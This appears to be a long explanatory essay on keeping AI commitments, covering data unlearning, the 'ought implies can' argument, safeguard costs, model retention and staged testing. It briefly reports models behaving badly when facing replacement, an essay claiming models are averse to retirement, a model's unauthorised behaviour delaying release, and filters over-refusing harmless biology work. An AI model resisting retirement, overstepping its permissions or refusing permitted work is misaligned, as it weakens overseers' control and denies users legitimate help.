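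Retraining from scratch without the messages automatically meets the strict definition, but it is expensive. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters, on 512 high-end chips for three days, or nearly 37,000 chip-hours. A well-funded company could do that occasionally, but not every time a user made a request. For today's large models, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls retraining "computationally prohibitive". A company can spread the cost by handling many requests in one run, if its promise allows users to wait that long.

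#### Training in separable parts

A company can reduce the computation needed for later deletions if it plans for them before training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, SISA, which stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The company splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. It feeds in each shard slice by slice and saves a copy of the model before every new slice. When the system answers a question, the models vote on the answer. To delete one person's data, the company goes back to the last copy saved before the slice that contained it and retrains only that model from there.

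With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, or about a quarter less time, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but then the company cannot use SISA to delete anything from that other data.

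The saving also shrinks as requests accumulate, since they soon affect every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saved time only while there were fewer than three requests per shard, or fewer than 60 requests for 20 shards. Adding shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the company must then train and maintain more models. Each model also learns from less data.

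Shi and colleagues applied a related idea to language models. They trained a shared model on public data, then trained a separate module on each of seven other collections, such as news articles or Reddit posts, while keeping the shared model fixed. A router chooses which modules handle each piece of text. Removing a module completely removes its collection from the model, with no retraining. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

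This flexibility reduced performance somewhat. A version with four modules averaged 47.8 on a set of tests, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the same data together, although joint training took about twice as much computing. The design works better for a publisher withdrawing its archive than for a single user withdrawing their posts. To remove one person's Reddit posts, the company would have to drop or retrain the whole Reddit module, and any data in the shared public part would remain.

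#### Changing or filtering a finished model

Most research on unlearning in language models concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts a finished model. A typical method changes the parameters to make the model worse at predicting the text to be forgotten, while a second term in the training objective is meant to preserve its performance on everything else. This takes far less computing than retraining. But Yoon and colleagues argue that most such methods only make certain outputs less likely, and don't ensure that the result resembles a retrained model. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content by rephrasing a question, asking it in another language or training the model a little further. Even quantisation, a routine way of compressing a model so that it needs fewer resources to run, can bring the content back.

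Researchers often test whether a model has forgotten deleted material by asking about it and counting wrong answers or refusals as success. But a model retrained without the material might still answer some of these questions correctly, because it could work out the answer or learn it elsewhere. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, a model that had never seen a collection of mathematical documents still reproduced 0.1% of a sample almost word for word, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on them. A model that refuses every question therefore scores better than one that never saw the data. Some benchmarks compare models with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues found that later studies sometimes dropped the comparison.

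Filters on the model's inputs or outputs need even fewer resources. They can stop the system from showing a user's address to strangers, which may be what the user most wants. But they don't change the model, so anyone who obtains it without the filter also gets the information.

As of 2026 these methods are improving, but the central difficulty remains. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* gives a mathematical limit on the chance that a treated model repeats the forgotten text exactly, but this provides little information about subtler influence. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that formal guarantees are not yet achievable for large networks, and that there is little agreement on how the legal right to erasure applies to language models. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, concluded that tests on a model alone cannot establish that data has been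 removed from the whole system, including its memories, indexes and later updates. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests designing data storage and training from the start to make deletion verifiable, as SISA does.

#### What "we can't delete it" means here

The company could keep the promise by retraining the model without the person's messages, so no proof rules it out. But retraining for every request would cost too much for almost any company, and no known method cheaply and verifiably removes one person's influence from a large language model that is already trained. Some companies have a more basic problem, because they never recorded whose messages went into which model and so don't know what to leave out when retraining. A company that trained its model in separable parts might fall behind rivals with more accurate models, which is a commercial reason against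 keeping the promise.

Separating these claims also shows what the company could promise. It could probably promise to delete the stored messages within 30 days, leave them out of every model it trains afterwards, and retire older models by a stated date. Each part can be checked, but together they offer less than a user might infer from "we will delete your data", because the messages would still have some influence on the current model until it was retired.

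### Does "we can't" remove the duty?

An organisation that cannot keep a commitment may conclude that it no longer has to. Spelled out for the user's messages, the argument runs:

1. If an organisation ought to do something, then it can do it.
2. This organisation cannot remove the user's messages from its model.
3. So it is not true that the organisation ought to remove them.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is the principle that "ought" implies "can". *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) rejects this principle but counts Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among those who support it. The principle is appealing because "ought" is supposed to guide action, and nobody can act on an instruction to do the impossible. Premise 2 is a factual claim, so it needs the kinds of evidence set out above.

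An organisation that has no duty to keep an infeasible commitment may still have a duty to do something else. Brennan and Southwood, who defend the principle, point out that ruling out one action often makes another the right one. Someone who has carelessly missed the only flight to a friend's wedding has no duty to be there, but ought to call and apologise.

#### "Can" may change its meaning

Premise 1 is plausible if "can't" means that a serious attempt would fail. Premise 2 is often true only in the sense that an attempt would be expensive or inconvenient. If "can" means something different in each premise, the conclusion does not follow. Gilabert holds that only a conflict with a hard constraint cancels a duty outright, while soft constraints affect how heavily the duty should weigh against other considerations.

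The word "we" can also refer to different agents. Brennan and Southwood insist that the duty and the inability must belong to the same agent. An engineer with no budget cannot retrain the model and so has no duty to do it, but the company that sets the budget may be able to.

A defender of the argument can reply that Gilabert's standard is too strict. No law of nature stops an untrained person from performing brain surgery, but we don't say they ought to operate. On Brennan and Southwood's definition, the lack of any known method can be enough to make premise 2 true. In the deletion case, this reply excuses the company from removing the messages cheaply from the existing model, but not from retraining the model, which it knows how to do.

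#### The organisation may have caused its own inability

Brennan and Southwood discuss an example by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, but at five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, just to see a film, so he can no longer keep his promise. If "ought" implies "can", he seems to have escaped his duty by making it impossible. A company is in much the same position if it promised to delete users' messages, then mixed them all into one training run and kept no record of them.

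Ordinary judgement tends to go against Adams. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* reports an experiment in which most participants said that a person ought to keep a promise he was unable to keep, but only when he was to blame for the inability. This is evidence about how people use the word "ought" and does not settle whether the principle is true, but it does suggest how users would receive the excuse.

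Brennan and Southwood reply that nobody would advise Adams at 5:45 to meet Brown at six. The sensible advice is to phone, apologise and make it up to Brown later. They apply the principle only to questions about what to do next. They treat blame and guilt as a separate matter, on which the principle does not excuse Adams. Under their test, a duty remains if someone who fails to fulfil it owes the people affected a justification and an apology, though something weightier may have overridden it. By contrast, a man whom children have tied to a tree owes no apology for failing to clear broken glass from the path.

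Unlike Adams, who could have kept his promise when he made it, a company that promises deletion from a model it has already trained may never have been able to keep its promise. If so, its fault was promising without checking. Estlund discusses the related case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. Some philosophers conclude that he ought not to accept. By the same reasoning, a company that knows it will never pay for deletion should perhaps not promise it, even though promising and then paying would be better.

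#### There may be a duty to become able

Gilabert argues that when the obstacle is a soft constraint, people can have "dynamic duties" to expand what they are able to do. A company that cannot delete data from this year's model could start recording where its training data came from, train the next model in separable parts, or pay for research. Premise 2 would still be true today, but it would not excuse the company from doing any of this.

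Such a duty has limits, because the effort may fail and the money could do good elsewhere. Gilabert gives the example of badly paid strikers, who may do better to demand a 10% raise they will probably get than a 20% raise they probably won't. A company faces a similar choice when it decides how ambitious a deletion system to build. But low odds do not always remove a duty to try. If someone threatens to kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, you ought to draw a card. How much an organisation should spend on becoming able to keep a commitment therefore depends on both the chance of success and what is at stake for the people affected.

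#### The organisation could decline to ship

The promise to delete data binds the company only if it collects the data and trains on them. It could leave users' messages out of training, or train the model and not release it. When the company says "we can't keep this commitment", it usually means "we can't keep it and also ship this product on this date". This objection applies to most commitments about AI systems, because an organisation can nearly always decide not to deploy a system. The main exceptions are commitments about systems already in use. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded, and customers such as hospitals may depend on a service that the company would otherwise switch off.

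Refusing to release a product can also do harm. If a model trained on patients' records finds cancers that doctors miss, withholding it to honour a promise about deletion would leave some patients undiagnosed. These patients are easy to overlook because they made no agreement with the company and may never learn what they lost. A company that relies on this argument should be able to show that the benefit is real, that no existing product already provides it, and that a version trained without the disputed data would be clearly worse.

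Anyone who replies that not shipping would be too great a sacrifice also gives up the original argument, because they admit that the company could have kept its commitment and are now weighing one duty against another. Shipping may sometimes be the right choice. But the users whose messages remain in the model could still fairly expect a justification and an apology, and on Brennan and Southwood's test that means the company still had a duty to them, although other duties outweighed it.

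## What it costs to keep a commitment

Safeguards can cost money, make a product slower or less accurate, and delay its release by months. Some of these burdens fall on people outside the organisation and never appear in its budget. Engineers who say that a commitment costs too much may be thinking only of money.

### Six currencies and a baseline

| Currency | What someone gives up | What to compare, with and without the safeguard |
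|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chip time and electricity | Computing used per 1,000 requests |
| Delay | Users' waiting time | Time from request to answer, including the slowest cases |
| Accuracy | Correct answers | Scores on the same test questions |
| Wrongly refused requests | Help for legitimate users | Share of harmless requests refused, for each group of users |
| Staff time | Hours for other work | Hours spent per case |
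| Postponed release | Weeks or months of use | Expected release dates |

The cost of a safeguard is the difference between the result a system gives with it and the result the same system would give without it, which is the baseline. If the baseline is wrong, a cost can be missed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos, which approved organisations can apply for, has looser ones.

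In September 2026, TechSpot reported scores for the previous version, 5.1, on a test of command-line coding. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the right baseline for measuring the effect of the safeguards, scored 60.9%. By that comparison, the safeguards lowered the score by about five points. The full reduction may be larger because Mythos has some safeguards too, though part of the gap may be chance. A team that instead used the older Fable 5 as its baseline, which scored 42%, would see a gain of nearly 14 points and conclude that the safeguards didn't reduce performance.

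A filter can also change after the test. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls a score measured with Anthropic's filters enabled "a moving target", because the company can retune them at any time. A cost estimate should therefore give the date and the version of the safeguard.

A model without a filter already refuses some harmless requests, so only the additional refusals should be attributed to the filter. Someone also has to read a sample of refused requests and judge which were harmless.

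### Fixed costs and per-use costs

An organisation pays some costs once, such as designing a filter, and others every time someone uses the system:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per use × number of uses)

If a team reports only an average cost per use, nobody can tell what will happen when use grows. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of why chatbots refuse requests, compared two ways of sorting refusals by their reason. A small classifier trained for the task cost about half a cent per 1,000 items, while the large general model GPT-4o cost about $10. Those prices are two years old, but the 2,000-to-one ratio shows how far per-use costs can differ for the same job.

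The small classifier also had a fixed cost, because somebody had to collect examples and train it. Suppose that came to $50,000. A company with 40,000 items a day would pay $400 a day for the large model and 20 cents for the small one, so the savings would cover the $50,000 in about four months. With 400 items a day, that would take 34 years.

### A person for every decision

Promises of human review consist almost entirely of per-use costs. Suppose a payments company uses software to decide whether to block suspicious payments, and promises that a person will review every decision. The software makes 40,000 decisions a day, and each review takes three minutes:

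40,000 × 3 minutes = 120,000 minutes = 2,000 hours a day

2,000 hours ÷ 6 hours of reviewing per person = 333.3, so 334 reviewers

If payments arrive seven days a week and reviewers work five, the company has to employ 468 people. If the number of payments doubles, the company needs twice as many reviewers.

If people reviewed only the riskiest 5%, or 2,000 decisions, the work would take 17 reviewers a total of 100 hours a day. This would be a different promise, so the company would have to reword it. It would also need a reliable way to rank decisions by risk, because reviewers would not see mistakes in decisions that the software ranked as safe. Reviewing a small random sample of the other 95% would show how many mistakes get through.

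The company could also keep its original promise with 112 reviewers by cutting each review to one minute. A person would still review every decision, but probably less carefully.

### What reviewers catch

An organisation can count its reviewers to measure what it spends on oversight, but the count won't show whether they notice mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a rule an agency can satisfy by having someone approve every output without reading it. Fourteen stress that officials may use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

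Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant, and so detained more people. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Training reduces the tendency to defer to a machine but does not remove it. But one evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

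Part of the trouble is that agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction this way is harder than making one.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which long asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

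The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had rejected.

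Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people might take more care with their own files. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

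The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of single commands. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones.

For the payments company, three numbers determine what review achieves:

errors caught = errors made × share that reach a reviewer × share the reviewer notices

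Suppose 1% of the 40,000 decisions are wrong, or 400 a day. If 334 reviewers see every decision and notice errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they catch about 54. Now suppose half the errors are among the riskiest 5% of decisions. If the company reviews only those, for six minutes each, it needs 34 reviewers. If they notice 60% of the errors they see, they catch 120, more than twice as many with about a tenth of the staff.

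These rates are invented or borrowed from a different task, and the company would have to measure its own, for instance by planting known errors among the cases. It should also count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Some ways of improving reviewers' attention also take more time. Green reports that people work better with software if they make a preliminary decision before they see its suggestion, so a reviewer has to examine each case from the start.

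An agency may also use human review to shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigation. Green argues that the leaders who chose the system and the companies that supplied it were more responsible than the officers who used it. Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they start. These steps add a fixed cost and a delay at the beginning, but they may save an agency from paying hundreds of reviewers who catch very little.

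### Training that protects privacy

A company that promises not to reveal personal data can limit what its model learns from any one piece of text. The strictest standard for this is differential privacy. It requires that adding or removing one item from the training data barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. For every set of possible models:

probability with the item ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

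The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Apart from that allowance, one item can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely if ε is 10. To meet the standard, engineers usually cap how far one training example can move the model at each step and then add random noise. The noise hides individual items but also makes the model learn less from everything else.

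*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained in this way, using the same mixture of data as for its earlier Gemma 2 models. Google acknowledged that private models still perform worse than ordinary ones, but said that researchers can steadily narrow the gap.

A later paper, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), measured part of the drawback by comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similarly sized model trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Each model's score is the percentage of factual statements in its answers that are supported.

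| Topics | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

The loss from privacy seems to be 9 to 11 points, but it looks larger if a user needs answers that are mostly right. On science topics, 27% of Gemma 3's answers and 10% of VaultGemma's had at least half of their statements supported. On AI topics, the shares were 47% and 27%.

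Gemma 3 is an imperfect baseline because VaultGemma was trained on the data used for an earlier generation of models, so part of the gap may come from Gemma 3's better data or training methods. A cleaner test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the protection and one without, but that would roughly double the computing needed for training. The comparison with GPT-2 is also uneven, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its training data contains no recent AI research. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 on science topics, where GPT-2's age matters less.

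How much accuracy a privacy commitment sacrifices depends heavily on how strict it is. *ScoreShield* (2026) applied differential privacy to retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering. In one set of tests, a 12-billion-parameter model answered about 46% of questions correctly without retrieval and 55% with ordinary retrieval. With private retrieval at a strict ε of 1, accuracy fell to 39%, which is worse than using no retrieval. An ε of 10 gave about 40%. Accuracy returned to between 52% and 55% only at an ε of 100, where the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing because its bound, e^100, is a 44-digit number.

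A company could save money by training an ordinary model and applying differential privacy only when it fine-tunes the model on its own data. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create "a false sense of security", because the original training data remain exposed. The company could still promise to protect the customer records used in fine-tuning, as long as it didn't describe the whole model as private.

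Private training also shows that one safeguard can have both a one-time expense and a lasting drawback. The company pays for the training once, but its users get less accurate answers for as long as the model is in service.

### Filters against dangerous misuse

Anthropic has published costs for successive versions of the filters that stop its models from helping with the most dangerous requests. Most of the figures come from its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026).

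| Version | Extra computing | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Intermediate design | 50% | Not given |
| Second version, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

For a service that spends $100 million a year on computing, the first version would add about $24 million, the intermediate design $50 million and the second version $1 million. Out of every million harmless requests, the first version would wrongly refuse 3,800 and the second 500. The company measured the versions on different models and traffic, so the comparison is approximate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version needed one-fortieth of the computing of the intermediate design, which is consistent with these estimates.

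*Constitutional Classifiers++* also acknowledges that the costs of the first version "limited the deployment viability" of the system. An engineer who called such filters too expensive in early 2025 would have had good evidence, but would have been wrong a year later. Anthropic now pays much less per use, though the new figures leave out the fixed cost of the research that made this possible.

An average refusal rate can also hide which users are wrongly refused most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions but 26% of expert ones. A working chemist would therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than the average suggests. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so Anthropic could reduce wrongful refusals by paying for more computing.

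Outside researchers have also found large differences between models. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of harmless biology records and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. A user who works with such records would want these figures, because a refusal rate for all of a company's traffic would reveal very little about how often a model refuses harmless biology work.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many wrongful refusals to avoid a delay. It blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model sooner, but people with biology questions got weaker answers. An update in August reduced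 these diversions by about 85%, but the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Diversions to a weaker model should be counted separately from the 0.05%, because the user still gets an answer. That answer may be good enough for a student with a homework question, but a researcher who needs the stronger model loses much more.

### Keeping retired models

AI companies regularly withdraw old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) raises several concerns about this practice. Users grow attached to particular models, and researchers lose the chance to study old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some models behaved badly when they faced replacement. More speculatively, models might have interests of their own that retirement affects.

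A promise to keep every model available would be expensive. Anthropic reported that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 18 models that developers could still use and 20 retired ones. Some names refer to the same underlying model, but keeping everything in service would roughly double the list of usable models, which would grow with each release.

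Storing a model costs far less than keeping it ready to answer. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company that keeps them can run the model again later. If the weights fill two terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost $600 a year. Keeping the model ready to answer might take one server with eight high-end chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $210,000 a year, or 350 times as much, and more if the model had enough users to need a second server. These sizes and prices are only illustrative, but they show why a company could easily promise to store a model and still refuse to promise to keep it running.

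Anthropic did split the commitment, and has treated the parts differently:

| Part | Type of cost | What Anthropic has promised or done |
|---|---|---|
| Store the weights | Small, for each model | Promised for at least the company's lifetime, for all publicly released models and others with significant internal use |
| Interview the model and write a report | One-off staff time | Promised when a model retires |
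| Warn users in advance | A short period of extra service | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Keep the model in service | Continuing, and higher with each model | Done for Claude Opus 3, but not promised for others |
| Act on what the model says it prefers | Varies with the request | No general promise; done in some cases when the cost is low |

Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that paying users could still use the model in the company's app and that developers could request access. In its retirement interview, the model had asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic has since retired other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.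 The company says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

A team can use the same method on other commitments that look unaffordable. The team lists each thing the commitment would give people, estimates its fixed and per-use costs, and works out which parts it can afford now. Storing the weights was especially worth doing early because deleting them is irreversible, and a company that keeps them can restore the service if it becomes cheaper.

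But storing old models' weights, which a company can afford, may not give people what they wanted. A customer whose software depends on an old model gains nothing from weights in storage. Some critics object to retirement itself. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired, and that retiring them is therefore disrespectful. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status. If they do, retirement harms the models too, and no company's accounts include that harm. Storage would then answer only part of the objection, because a stored model isn't running.

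### Is it really too expensive?

A claim that a commitment "costs too much" is incomplete without a stated alternative. For the payments company, 2,000 hours of review a day at $30 an hour would cost $60,000. An AI model could instead read about 3,000 words on each case and write a short judgement. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $40 per million of output, so with 4,000 tokens in and 300 out for each case, AI review would cost about $1,760 a day. But it would not keep a promise that *a person* will review each decision. The company would have to change the promise openly and test whether the AI reviewer catches the errors that matter.

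The company should also compare the cost of review with the harm it prevents. If a wrongly blocked payment usually causes a few minutes of inconvenience, $60,000 a day is hard to justify. That spending might be reasonable if blocked payments leave people unable to pay rent.

An organisation may also call a commitment too expensive because it would have to pay to remove a burden that now falls on others. Permission requests cost a software company almost nothing because its users do the reviewing, which many of them avoid. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched the permission checks off or told the tool to stop asking about certain commands. The automated check uses computing instead of users' time, and in August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team customers for it, so the company now bears that expense. Similarly, a promise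 to reduce wrongful refusals would shift a burden from chemists and biologists back to the company that runs the filter.

Some costs will also be lower next year. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that Fable 5.1 cost the same as its predecessor, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but that Anthropic had cut by 75% the charge for rereading information the model had already processed. A safeguard that rereads the same long rulebook for every case would benefit most from that change. Ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 came out at $8 and $40, which would make the AI reviewer in the example a fifth cheaper.

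Not every cost falls over time. Three minutes of a reviewer's time will cost at least as much next year, and the company may have more decisions to review. The loss of accuracy from private training may shrink, but only if somebody continues the research. The misuse filters became cheaper because Anthropic spent a year redesigning them. An organisation that postpones a commitment until it costs less should therefore be able to name who is working to reduce the cost, and set a date for estimating it again.

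## Testing a commitment before relying on it

A cost estimate for a safeguard assumes that it works, but only tests can show whether it does. Teams should usually run the cheapest tests first, because these may reveal a problem before the team runs more expensive tests, some of which put real people at risk. A few colleagues can find a contradiction between two promises in an afternoon. Amsterdam spent about half a million euros on software for screening welfare applications, then abandoned it after a trial on real applicants.

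### Before anyone builds anything

*Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that teams often cannot fix ethical problems once they have trained and released a model. It also cites estimates that about 85% of AI projects fail because they cost more than they bring in, perform too poorly to be useful, meet no real need or cause unacceptable harm. The paper's method is meant to catch such problems while a team still has several ideas to choose from. People from different disciplines compare 10 to 20 ideas side by side in no more than two hours, weighing each idea's benefits against its technical, financial and ethical risks and the risk that nobody will use it.

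The professionals who tried the method were willing to discuss ethical concerns this early, and they identified ideas with low risk and high benefit. The study was exploratory and does not show whether those ideas would have succeeded as products. Still, comparing ideas this way can help a team find a product for which commitments are easier to keep. For example, a housing agency could use AI to help people complete their applications instead of using it to reject applicants.

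The team should also ask whether the system would work at all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and others, 2022) argues that debates about AI ethics often assume that systems work, although many in use do not do what their makers claim. Some attempt the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others contain engineering mistakes, break down in use or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. A high accuracy figure can hide such failures. If 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent, a program that never flags any is right 97% of the time but catches no fraud. The team therefore needs to compare the system with something simple, such as a one-line rule or the way staff do the work now.

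### Seven tests, from cheap to expensive

| Test | Question it answers | What it cannot show | Who takes part | Result that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | Do the promises contradict each other, the law or the design? | Whether anything works | Legal, ethics and technical staff | A contradiction that no rewording or redesign removes |
| Short technical trial | Can the method work on our own data? | How often it fails | Two or three engineers and someone who knows the data | The necessary data or records do not exist |
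| Offline evaluation | Does the system meet the threshold on past cases? | How it performs on new cases | Technical staff and a tester from outside the team | It misses the threshold on cases it has not seen |
| Shadow run | Does it still meet the threshold on today's cases? | What changes once people act on its output | Technical staff, and staff who judge the same cases independently | It misses the threshold or does worse than current practice |
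| Pilot | What happens to people and to the work? | Rare failures and slow harms | The staff who will use it, the people it affects, and a named owner | Harm above a limit set beforehand |
| Drill | Can staff stop the system and undo its mistakes? | Whether they would notice an unexpected failure | Whoever is on duty | Stopping takes longer than promised |
| Monitoring | Does the organisation still keep the commitment? | Failures that nobody measures | The owner, technical staff and whoever handles complaints | The system misses the threshold for a set period |

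The housing agency promised to tell applicants the reasons for a refusal. In a desk check, its staff might notice that the agency has also promised to delete each application as soon as it reaches a decision. If it deleted applications that early, it could not check its letters against the file, and it would have no record of the case when an applicant appealed. The agency would have to keep the data until the time for appeals had passed, and reword its promise about deletion.

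For the technical trial, two engineers could pull 50 old refusals and check whether the log lists every rule each applicant failed. Many programs stop at the first failed rule to save time. If this one does, the other reasons are not in the log, and better letter-writing software cannot supply them. Fifty files are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to reveal this kind of problem.

The offline evaluation is the first test that needs a numerical threshold. The agency wants 98% of its letters to give every reason. If it checks 200 letters and finds four faulty ones, the sample meets that target exactly, but the true share of faulty letters could still be as high as 5%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% are faulty, the agency must check 149 letters and find no faults, or check 500 and find no more than four faulty ones.

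In a shadow run, the software handles live cases but its output affects nobody. The agency's tool would write a letter for each new refusal, while staff wrote and sent their own. This would reveal problems that testing on old files cannot, such as a new application form that the tool misreads. The run would not show whether applicants understand the letters, or whether officers read files less carefully once they rely on the tool.

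A pilot is a limited use with real effects, perhaps in one office, and can uncover problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. The agency could do the same with its letters by turning each kind of mistake found in the pilot into a test case for the next version.

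The head of admissions could run a drill by ordering a halt to automated refusals on an ordinary working day, without warning. The agency would time how long letters kept going out, and see whether staff could process applications by hand and correct letters already in the post. It could also plant a faulty letter beforehand to see whether anyone noticed. Once the tool is in general use, the agency monitors it by repeating the check on a fresh sample each month, and whenever the rules, the form or the model changes.

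Each test needs a stopping rule, a result that ends or changes the project. The rule must be fixed in advance because people who have spent a year on a system can usually find a reason why a bad result does not count. A useful rule specifies the threshold, the sample, who decides and what happens next. It can allow a repair if the team then tests the repaired system on new cases.

A stopping rule also lets outsiders check the decision. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's statement did not define the bar, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company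 had set it before testing or whether the next version met the same one.

### Why no sample can show "never"

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and a team tests it on *n* cases drawn at random. The chance that the team sees no failure at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the system fails once in 1,000 cases, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. A commitment to fewer than 1 failure in a million cases therefore needs about three million such trials to support it, and no number of trials can show that the failure rate is zero.

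A low failure rate can still mean many failures in use. The payments company that makes 40,000 decisions a day could pass 3,000 trials without a failure and still make nearly 40 mistakes a day. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000.

The calculation depends on three assumptions that are easy to break:

- The trials have to resemble the cases that will arise in use. If only 60 of the 3,000 came from applicants who needed an interpreter, the test rules out only a failure rate above about 5% for them. It reveals almost nothing about people who are trying to make the system fail, because they choose their cases.
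- The tester has to recognise a failure. If testers notice only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials support "fewer than 1 in 500".
- The cases have to be new to the system. A team that finds failures, repairs them and runs the same 3,000 cases again learns whether it has repaired those cases.

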